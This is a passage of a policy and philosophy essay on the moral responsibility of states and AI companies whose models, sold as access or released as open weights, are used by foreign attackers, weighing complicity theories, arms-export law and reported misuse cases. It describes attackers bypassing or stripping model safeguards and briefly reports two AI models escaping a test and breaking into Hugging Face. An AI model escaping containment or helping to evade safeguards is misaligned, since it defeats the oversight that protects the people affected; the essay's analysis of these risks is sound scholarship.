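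Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that complicity depends on causation. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs through principals. Someone who pays a hitman helps to cause the death, but only the hitman kills. Someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the tools actually helped, even if the burglar could have got in without them. On this view, A's side is complicit if the model helped B to break into the hospitals. If B bought access and then carried out the attack without using the model, the sale may still have been wrong, but it did not make anyone an accomplice to the attack.

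Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks that ordinary cases of this kind need no special theory. Someone who gives a robber a gun in exchange for a quarter of the loot is liable because she culpably risked causing a robbery, just as she would be if she had built an unreliable machine to carry it out. He thinks causation can't explain liability in a case he calls Assassination Fund, where hundreds of criminals send a villain money to hire a hitman and the total far exceeds the hitman's fee. No single donation makes a difference, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Kutz can explain this more easily than Gardner can. But the donors all wanted the victim dead, which is not true of companies that sell B models, so the example does little to show that Kutz is right about sellers.

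Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. According to Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, their 2013 book gives this formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Responsibility* depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily and knew both that she was contributing and that it was wrong. *Badness* is how bad the principal's wrong was. *Contribution* covers how essential her help was, how close it was to the harm and whether she could have reversed it. *Shared purpose* is how far her aims matched the principal's. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but her responsibility is zero, so her blame is also zero.

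Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down the hospitals scores 0.9 for badness and the model's contribution scores 0.7. The ministry's responsibility is 0 if it had no reason for suspicion, 0.5 if it had good reason for suspicion but did not ask, and 1 if it knew. Shared purpose is 1 if the ministry wanted the attack to succeed and 0 otherwise. The three accounts apply to the ministry roughly as follows.

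| What the ministry knew when it approved the sale | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious, after a proper check | Not an accomplice | Contributed, but has an excuse | 0 |
| Good reason to suspect B, but it did not ask | Probably not an accomplice | Accomplice | 0.32 |
| B's plan, but it cared only about the sale | Doubtful | Accomplice | 0.63 |
| B's plan, and it wanted the attack to succeed | Accomplice | Accomplice | 1.63 |

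Oddly, badness does not affect the second half of the formula, so sharing a pickpocket's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. It is therefore safer to use the formula to compare contributors to the same wrong, as the table does.

The accounts disagree most about the seller who knows about the harm and does not care. On this case, Gardner's account and Lepora and Goodin's are more convincing. The patients in C were harmed by what the model helped B do, and that harm is no less because the ministry did not want the hospitals to close.

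### What an exporter has to know

Criminal lawyers disagree about what an accomplice must know or intend. Bazargan-Forward describes three positions: that she must want the crime to succeed, that she need only know that she is helping, and that the requirement varies with the crime. Governments set a more definite standard for weapons in the Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in 2014.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows, when it authorises the export, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the potential for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must refuse if, after considering ways to reduce the danger, it finds an "overriding" risk.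 New Zealand has declared that it reads this as a substantial risk. British guidelines instead require ministers to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the goods in a serious violation of humanitarian law.

Suppose an official in A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will attack hospitals. A test like the one in Article 6 would let him approve the sale, because he does not *know* that B will attack them. The British test would forbid the sale, since a 30 per cent chance of closing a country's hospitals is surely a clear risk. "Overriding" is less definite, because he might take it as permission to weigh the risk against the benefits of the sale.

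A test of knowledge also rewards an official who avoids finding things out. Courts deal with this through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which the US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011) covers someone who believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. If the ministry notices that B's registered office is a rented mailbox and closes the file to avoid learning more, it comes close to that standard. An official who never looked at the address is merely negligent. Barrera, in *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, cites a ranking from American commercial law that places those who intend the loss first, then those who know, then the negligent, and then the party who simply could have avoided the loss most cheaply.

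The treaty would not govern B's purchase, because it covers conventional weapons such as tanks, missiles and small arms, with their ammunition and parts, and not a model on a company's server. The United States never ratified it, though China joined in 2020. But a ministry deciding whether to let a company sell a hacking capability faces the same problem as one deciding whether to export a missile. "Clear risk" is the better guide for both, because officials usually can't be certain what a buyer will do until the buyer has done it.

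### The F-35 cases

Courts in Britain and the Netherlands have considered the clear-risk test in disputes over parts for the F-35, an American-designed fighter aircraft that Israel has used in Gaza. According to the Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025), the British government concluded in September 2024 that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. It found a clear risk and suspended licences for equipment that Israeli forces might use in Gaza. But it exempted F-35 parts for a pool of spares shared by all the countries that fly the aircraft. The Defence Secretary had advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel without disrupting the whole programme, and that adversaries would take advantage of any weakness.

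Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, but in June 2025 the High Court refused it permission to bring the case. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025) explains, the judges considered the decision a matter for ministers and Parliament. The treaties Al-Haq relied on were not part of domestic law, and the government had openly departed from its own guidelines, as the guidelines allowed. The judges also reasoned that the exception had not created the danger to people in Gaza and that ending it would not remove the danger. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. According to GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by a legal group on Al-Haq's side, this ended the case in the British courts without a ruling that the exports complied with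 humanitarian law.

In February 2024 Dutch campaigners won a ruling from the Hague Court of Appeal, which found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the government to stop supplying Israel with F-35 parts, as Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) recounts. On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands overturned that judgment because it was for the minister, not the court, to assess the risk. But it gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence by the clear-risk test and left the ban in place in the meantime. The government then decided to keep the ban, according to *Crucial victory*, a statement by PAX, one of the organisations that had sued.

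Neither country's highest ruling on the matter decided whether the exports were wrong. WorldECR's *Dutch Supreme Court orders government to reassess ban on F-35 parts* (2025) reports that the Dutch judges, too, thought courts should show considerable restraint on foreign policy and security. C should therefore not expect A's courts to stop A from licensing AI exports that A considers vital to its security, but A may still have done wrong by licensing them. The British government had itself found the clear risk, so it could not plead ignorance and had to argue that the exports were worth the risk.

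Britain's main argument was that it could not separate one customer from the rest. An AI company could rarely use this argument, because it can close B's account without affecting anyone else's. The Dutch court also held that the Arms Trade Treaty does not oblige a state to reassess an existing licence when circumstances change, according to *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch law article on the ruling. That would be a poor rule for remote access, because the company supplies B again each time the model carries out a command, whereas an arms maker has finished supplying a part once it is delivered.

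### Mexico and the American gun makers

A foreign state can also sue the companies. In 2021 Mexico sued a group of American gun makers, including Smith & Wesson, over weapons that drug cartels had used in Mexico. Dealers in the United States had sold the guns to buyers acting for traffickers, who smuggled them over the border. A 2005 American law protects gun makers from most claims over other people's crimes, so Mexico had to show that the makers had helped dealers break the law.

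On 5 June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun makers aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales to traffickers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an accomplice must take part in a crime as something he wishes to bring about. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers had assisted. It complained that the makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and did not cut off supplies. But the makers sold mostly to wholesalers, and the Court regarded their failure to police dealers further down the chain as an omission. Mexico also objected to pistols with Spanish names and Mexican themes, which the Court thought might appeal to many lawful buyers.

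Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v United States* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have used and encouraged him to buy more. The decision in Mexico's case ended its claims against the gun makers. Mexico had also sued five gun dealers in Arizona, and in 2024 a federal judge let part of that case go ahead.

The judgment helps A if C complains only that A promotes AI exports in general and knows that some customers will be criminals. It helps much less if the trade ministry approved B's order, since C can then point to the particular sale and to what officials knew about the buyer. The Court was also applying a demanding standard under a law meant to protect gun makers. Someone who keeps supplying a dealer he knows is arming murderers does wrong even if no court will hold him liable.

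### Chips, whole systems and paid access

States export AI in several forms that give the seller different amounts of control. A company that sells *chips* does not decide which models the buyer will run on them and may not learn where they end up after a resale. A *full system* combines chips, models and applications, often with staff to install and maintain it, so the seller knows more about what the buyer wants. With *paid remote access*, the seller keeps the model and can watch how the customer uses it.

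The American government has promoted all three. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In July President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. In January 2026 the department began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A government that promotes exports has a stronger reason to check who the buyers are than one that only fails to regulate them.

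It can also stop them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A state with such powers could hardly tell C that it couldn't affect what its companies sold. If it has tested a model, it also knows roughly what the model can do, though it could still say that it had no reason to suspect B.

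China's exports of surveillance systems show how a seller can become more closely involved. The New York Times reported in 2019 that a Chinese-built camera network for Ecuador's police also sent footage to the country's domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of harassing political opponents. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents, which Huawei denied. If that report is right, the employees were participants even on Kutz's account, which is the most lenient to sellers. The victims were citizens of the buyer's country, but they opposed the officials who spied on them.

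Foreign armed forces also buy American AI. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records for the investigation and had not read the customer's files. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

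### Harm through the seller's own servers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains some of the best evidence of harm to foreigners through remote access. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used the company's Claude models at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen files. The group mostly attacked Ukrainian and other European organisations, but it also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The people in those records were third-country victims, since they had no part in building Claude or in Russia's war.

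Another group, which included two undergraduates and was probably based in Changsha, China, targeted about fifty organisations. It took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report covers state surveillance and weapons software in cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

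Anthropic did not knowingly sell its services to all these people. The company does not offer Claude in Russia or China, so users there have to disguise themselves or go through a middleman. Others steal access. A French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. For a month, he ran his operation entirely on *API keys* (the codes that let a customer's software use a model) that he had stolen from Anthropic's customers. Criminals also used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks. These cases are partly thefts, although the thieves never got the model's weights, and the customers who left their keys exposed share the blame.

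People can even use a model without knowing it. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). One request came from a user probably linked to the Chinese military and included surveillance footage of a person the user was tracking. If Claude's answer helped, Anthropic contributed to the surveillance, but when it opened the account it could not have known this would happen.

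Anthropic chose these cases itself and describes them as notable, not typical. It tries to judge how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have without it, and it thinks several campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. Apart from one case of distillation, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it says strong safeguards limit their use for hacking. The report still establishes that foreign governments and criminals already use American models to harm people in other countries. A's ministers could not call B's attack unforeseeable after September 2026. They could hardly do so before then either, because Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had already described a Chinese state-sponsored operation that used Claude.

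### Whether the power to cut B off counts for or against A

Exporters usually defend a risky sale by pointing to the contract's conditions, their monitoring, and their power to cut the customer off. The conditions are the weakest of these safeguards, because B will readily sign a promise not to attack hospitals whether or not it intends to keep it. The promise mainly gives the company a clear right to close the account later, and perhaps some evidence that B lied.

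Monitoring is more useful, but attackers now work quickly. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who started with a single stolen code took full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A company that takes a day to notice will be too late to protect that victim, though it may protect the next one. Microsoft's experience also shows that a company that respects its customers' privacy may see how much data they store but not what the data contains.

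A company that can cut off B's access can greatly reduce the harm. Suppose B plans to attack ten hospital groups in C, one a day, and each attack causes a loss of 10 million dollars. After each attack, there is a 50 per cent chance that the company notices and closes the account before the next. The expected number of attacks is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on for ten terms, or about 2, so C's expected loss falls from 100 million dollars to about 20 million. If the company had instead sold B a copy of the weights, it could not have stopped the later attacks.

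But the same power makes it harder to excuse the company's failure to stop an attack. Barrera holds that how responsible a person is depends on her ability to act otherwise. Gardner thinks that failing to prevent someone else's wrong can be complicity, though it usually is not, because each of us is better placed to prevent our own wrongs than other people's. The company is an exception, since nobody else can stop the model from following B's instructions. If the company notices the first attack and leaves the account open because B pays well, it knowingly helps with the remaining nine, which cost C 90 million dollars.

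Retaining control therefore makes a sale easier to justify, but it also leaves the exporter with less excuse if it fails to use that control. Exporters might want to give up control for this reason, but they would still have to answer for that choice. A company that had sold B the weights could do nothing more after the first attack, but it could have sold access instead. Barrera calls such help *avertible*, because the seller could have reached its goal in a less harmful way, and he ranks it as the most blameworthy kind of unintended help. A company that avoids monitoring its customers in order to know nothing about them is wilfully blind and no less to blame.

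A is further removed than the company, because its officials do not see B's commands. Its responsibility depends on whether it made the company check customers and watch for attacks, and on whether it passed on what its intelligence services knew. If those services learned that B was attacking hospitals through the company's servers and A let the account run, perhaps to keep watching B, then A and the company could both have stopped the attack, but only A knew about it.

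Even if a sale was reasonable when the ministry approved it, A may still have a duty to reduce the damage. Barrera argues that permissible help with another's wrong may carry such a duty, and that someone who ignores it is to blame for doing so but not for the original help. In the export version, the company may have a record of the commands B gave the model, which C's hospitals could use to find out which machines B reached and what it changed. Victims of a stolen or downloaded model would have to work this out themselves. A should make sure C gets the record quickly, even if it also reveals how long the company took to notice what B was doing.

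## Open release, and the reply that others would have supplied it anyway

An exporter that catches gang B attacking hospitals can close B's account and give country C a record of what B did. A company that publishes its model's weights can do neither, and it has no chance to ask who B is. In the open-release version of the hospital case, nobody in state A intended an attack or had heard of B. But thousands of people downloaded the model, so someone was almost certain to misuse it, even if each person was unlikely to.

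*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published. If the company fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. One expert can also strip out the safeguards and publish the altered copy for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. A company deciding whether to publish therefore has to consider the most dangerous version that a skilled outsider could make from its model.

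### Whether foreseeing some misuser is enough

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold that people who build civilian AI are responsible for the uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended. They imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who sets it off without ever having heard of it is not to blame for the death, but someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame for the injury, even if he refused to think about what would happen. In another example, country Y uses a model from country X to spread disinformation before country Z's elections. They consider such attacks foreseeable, and their argument does not require anyone in X to have known about Y's plans.

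This standard seems to cover too much, since carmakers can foresee crashes and knife makers can foresee stabbings. Trusilo and Danks reply to a similar point about hammers that AI is different because it multiplies what other technologies can do, but electricity does that too. A better reply is that a foreseeable harm calls for a justification, which the knife maker can easily give. Cooks need knives, and one more knife on sale adds almost nothing to what a murderer can do. Whether A's company can justify its release depends on how much harm it should have expected, what it did to reduce that harm, and what good the release does.

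We usually excuse a seller who knew nothing about a buyer because the seller could not have found out. The company's ignorance of B is less of an excuse, because it could have sold access and checked its customers but chose a method of distribution that made checking impossible. It may have had good reasons, unlike the man in Firearm Dump, who only wanted to get rid of his guns. But C's complaint is hard to express as complicity, since the company made no particular sale to B, and easier to express as recklessness in releasing the system.

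Trusilo and Danks think that precautions can reduce or even remove a developer's responsibility. They recommend testing how much a system helps novices and experts, hiding a watermark in the weights so that investigators can trace a copy, and monitoring for misuse. A publisher can do the testing as well as anyone, but the watermark helps only if investigators get hold of B's copy. The publisher cannot monitor what B does on its own computers, so it has to take most of its precautions to protect C before the release. Forbidding misuse in the licence also does little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

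Scientists had the same argument long before AI. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that would help show whether an atomic bomb was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris published anyway, replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because similar American work had already reached the press. After the war the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that society should not hold scientists responsible for how others use their discoveries, because the burden would cripple research. The philosopher Heather Douglas answered in 2003 that scientists, like everyone else, must not be reckless or negligent. She argued that they can be free of that duty only if they let somebody else oversee their work.

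A later dispute concerned two teams that had made bird flu pass between ferrets through the air. In 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In 2012 it approved revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both. Nobody could name a person who would misuse them, but few people thought this settled whether to publish. The case for caution is stronger with AI, because a reader of the papers would still need a laboratory and years of training, whereas a model supplies much of the skill.

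### What people have done with open models

The closest real events to the hospital case took place in Argentina. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about research by the security company CrowdStrike on four groups that carried out attacks between May and August 2026. A group working in Spanish and English targeted Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organisations, apparently stealing medical records from at least one. It used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly using Claude but also a DeepSeek model.

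These attacks do not show that open release is the main danger. The four groups relied largely on Claude, which is closed, and mostly used older models against weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so the attackers may not have needed the published weights. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria mostly use closed AI models to plan attacks.

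But misuse of a closed model is much easier to discover. Anthropic can search its records, as it did for its September report, whereas someone who runs a downloaded copy leaves no record with the developer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that attackers can disable watermarks, which makes it hard to trace an attack to a particular open model. CrowdStrike could study these four groups because they had all left their systems open to anyone on the web. If B is more careful than they were, C may never learn whose model B used.

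Some attackers have chosen open models deliberately. Callahan's *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who tried Claude, OpenAI's Codex and about half a dozen other tools before settling on DeepSeek. According to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear used malware called LAMEHUG that queried Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to explore victims' computers and collect documents. Ukraine's cyber emergency team had reported the malware in attacks on government bodies in 2025. The malware used a copy of the model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts published models, so Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access even though Alibaba could not recall the weights.

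Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malicious software. If a state's own hackers use a model built in that state, their victims can complain about the attack itself without having to argue about who enabled it.

### How much Moonshot's precautions achieved

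On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the Chinese company Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. In 1 of 10 attempts, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. It was still well behind the best American models, but anyone who read the public assessment could now foresee its misuse.

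Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Moonshot then tested how often several models could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
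| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The model Moonshot published is far better at hacking than the one the two governments tested in July.

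The 81 per cent score is also for the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker can train that model further. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. They add that an attacker may be able to supply the missing information while the model is running. They describe filtering data before a model's main training, but K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and may have kept what K3 learned about hacking.

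Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the danger, reducing it and publishing the results. The results also prove that it knew what it was releasing, but it would be perverse to blame Moonshot more than a company that never tested its model. It remains an open question whether a model that exploits four out of five flaws was safe enough to publish. K3.1 Pro's size offers some protection, since few gangs have the computers to run a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Other open models are cheap to use, however. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, which got further.

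### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check what a developer says about its model and look for flaws or biases that the developer missed. Researchers can also study how the model works inside, which remote access usually does not allow. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Universities and small companies can build on a model they could not afford to train. Openness also spreads power that would otherwise belong to a few companies in one or two countries.

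People in poorer countries have much to gain from open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Open models can also cost much less to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a task that both models could solve reliably cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The United States took away Anthropic's two best models for several weeks in 2026, but no foreign government can take away a model that people have already downloaded.

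Defenders can run an open model on their own computers without sending patients' records or details of an attack to another company. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, to investigate and contain the breach. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safer. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

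Many of these benefits come from models that pose little danger to hospitals. A model that recognises diseased cassava leaves can't break into a network, so the farmers' gains aren't a reason to publish one that can. The argument from defence applies to powerful models, but a company can at first give them only to defenders. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This gives defenders a head start, but hospitals in poor countries, which need the most time, may be the last to become vetted partners.

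Even if publishing a powerful model does foreigners more good than harm overall, C's patients could object that the benefits went to other people. Similarly, a surgeon who carelessly injures a patient is accountable to that patient even if he has saved a hundred others.

A's best reply is that the release was a good bet for every country, including C. Suppose that 50 countries each gain 10 million dollars from the model and each has a 2 per cent chance of suffering the 100-million-dollar attack. Each country then expects to gain 8 million dollars (10 − 0.02 × 100), and C might reasonably have accepted the risk, much as people accept a vaccine with rare side effects. But if C has old hospital computers and few engineers, it may gain only 1 million dollars and face a 10 per cent chance of attack. It then expects to lose 9 million dollars, and the farmers' gains do not make the bet fair to C.

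A also has to treat good and bad uses consistently. If A has nothing to do with the attack because B freely chose how to use the model, then A deserves no credit for the cassava, because the farmers also chose freely.

### Publishing, funding, urging and permitting

A state is most closely involved when its own institutions publish the model. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. If such a model proved dangerous, the government could not say that a private company had decided to release it.

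A state that only funds the work contributes to the model but leaves the choice of release to the company. It could still have made its funding conditional on safety tests, and a government that pays for a powerful model without asking how the company will release it has been careless with other people's safety as well as its own money.

Both leading AI powers urge openness. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 endorsed open weights, and in August 2025 China's State Council called for a flourishing open-source ecosystem. Beijing's city government publicised Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* before the weights were out. This publicity probably adds little to its responsibility, since Moonshot had already announced the release. A government that persuaded a reluctant company to publish a model that both knew to be dangerous would bear much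 more responsibility.

Both states also permit such releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not yet cover open ones. This is odd, because open models are the ones that nobody can withdraw after release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly concerned with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

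The complaint that a state merely permitted a release is weak, since every state permits most things. It is stronger if the state knew what a particular model could do and had the power to stop its release. The British and American testers knew what Kimi K3 could do but could not stop Moonshot from releasing it. The Chinese government could, and the testers' results were public before the weights were due to be released.

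### "Someone else would have supplied it"

A's minister also replies that if A's company had not published its model, a rival country's company would have published an equally good one, and B would have used that to attack the same hospitals. The minister concludes that the release made no difference to C, and that people are not responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

Defenders of the British slave trade made the same argument when they said that France would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. William Wilberforce told Parliament in 1789 that the same reasoning would excuse robbery and murder whenever somebody else would have committed them.

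The minister may be right about the facts, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. People who assess open models speak of *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Tse and colleagues think that a model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. This is a sensible way to decide whether a release is worth its dangers.

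But models with similar scores are not always substitutes. DeepSeek's model failed 14.3 per cent of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro may have solved some of those. The four groups CrowdStrike described switched between models to take advantage of differences in their safeguards. A second model is useful to an attacker who does this, even if it is no better than the first.

Small additions also accumulate. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each slightly better than the last, and each release raises the yearly chance of a major attack on hospitals by 1 percentage point. The chance has risen by 10 points, yet every company can say it added only one. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar case in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes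 a single bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. Glover argued that each bandit still causes a hundredth of the harm to each villager, even if nobody can notice it.

Glover's answer does not help if A and its rival both publish models and either model would have been enough for the attack, because then neither release made even a small difference. Derek Parfit discussed this kind of *overdetermination* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible for that set are the smallest group such that, if they had all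 acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed. In the shooting, the group includes both gunmen but no bystanders. In the AI case, it includes A and its rival but not D, the rich country that never built a model.

If a rival holds back its AI because state A has already published its own, A is the only supplier. A's defence that the rival would have supplied it anyway is then like that of a gunman who points to a second gunman waiting round the corner, who may be wicked but did not shoot anybody.

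The minister's reply is more relevant to what A should have done before the release. If holding back would have protected nobody, A had less reason to make sacrifices to hold back, as Christian Barry accepts. A state might even do some good by publishing, if its cautious release kept a reckless one off the market. In a similar and well-known example by Bernard Williams, a chemist named George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams doubted that this settled what George should do, but George could at least slow the work down by accepting. K3.1 Pro could not keep a reckless release off the market, because DeepSeek's model was already available and stayed available.

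The argument leads to an absurd result when both racing states use it. A says that its rival would have published anyway, and the rival says the same about A. If both excuses work, neither state answers for an attack that the two could have prevented by holding back together. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes managing AI's risks as a collective action problem that needs governments to coordinate. One way to test A's sincerity is to ask whether it offered to hold back if its rival did, on terms that each could verify. A has a much better excuse if its rival refused such an offer than if A never made one.

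### If the rival is eight months behind

Rivals rarely publish equal models on the same day. Suppose the rival's model would arrive eight months after A's. While one such model is freely available, people use it to do $30 million of damage a month to the world's hospitals. A second model adds $3 million a month, because it suits some of these people better than the first. The damage stops after 24 months, when hospitals have replaced their vulnerable systems.

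| Damage in millions of dollars | Months 1–8 | Months 9–24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 8 × 30 = 240 | 16 × 33 = 528 | 768 |
| Only the rival publishes | 0 | 16 × 30 = 480 | 480 |
| Difference made by A | 240 | 48 | 288 |

A's release adds 288 million dollars of damage, from eight months of misuse and the extra misusers after that. This assumes that hospitals will finish their repairs by a fixed date. If they start only when a dangerous model appears, withholding the model postpones most of the damage instead of preventing it, and A's release adds only 48 million dollars. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but the lag protects only the defenders who use it to prepare.

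Eight months is longer than most current estimates of this lag. AISI compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in mid-2026, as did *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also compared the models' general ability since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also compares general ability, by finding when a closed model first matched each open model's score. The last column of the table below applies the example's assumptions to each gap.

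| What was compared | Gap in months | Damage A's release would add (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, open and closed models (AISI) | 4 to 7 | 180 to 261 |
| Hacking, open and closed models (Barry) | 6 to 7 | 234 to 261 |
| General ability, open and closed models (Epoch AI) | 4 on average | 180 |
| General ability, best Chinese and best American open models (Raschka) | about 3 | 153 |

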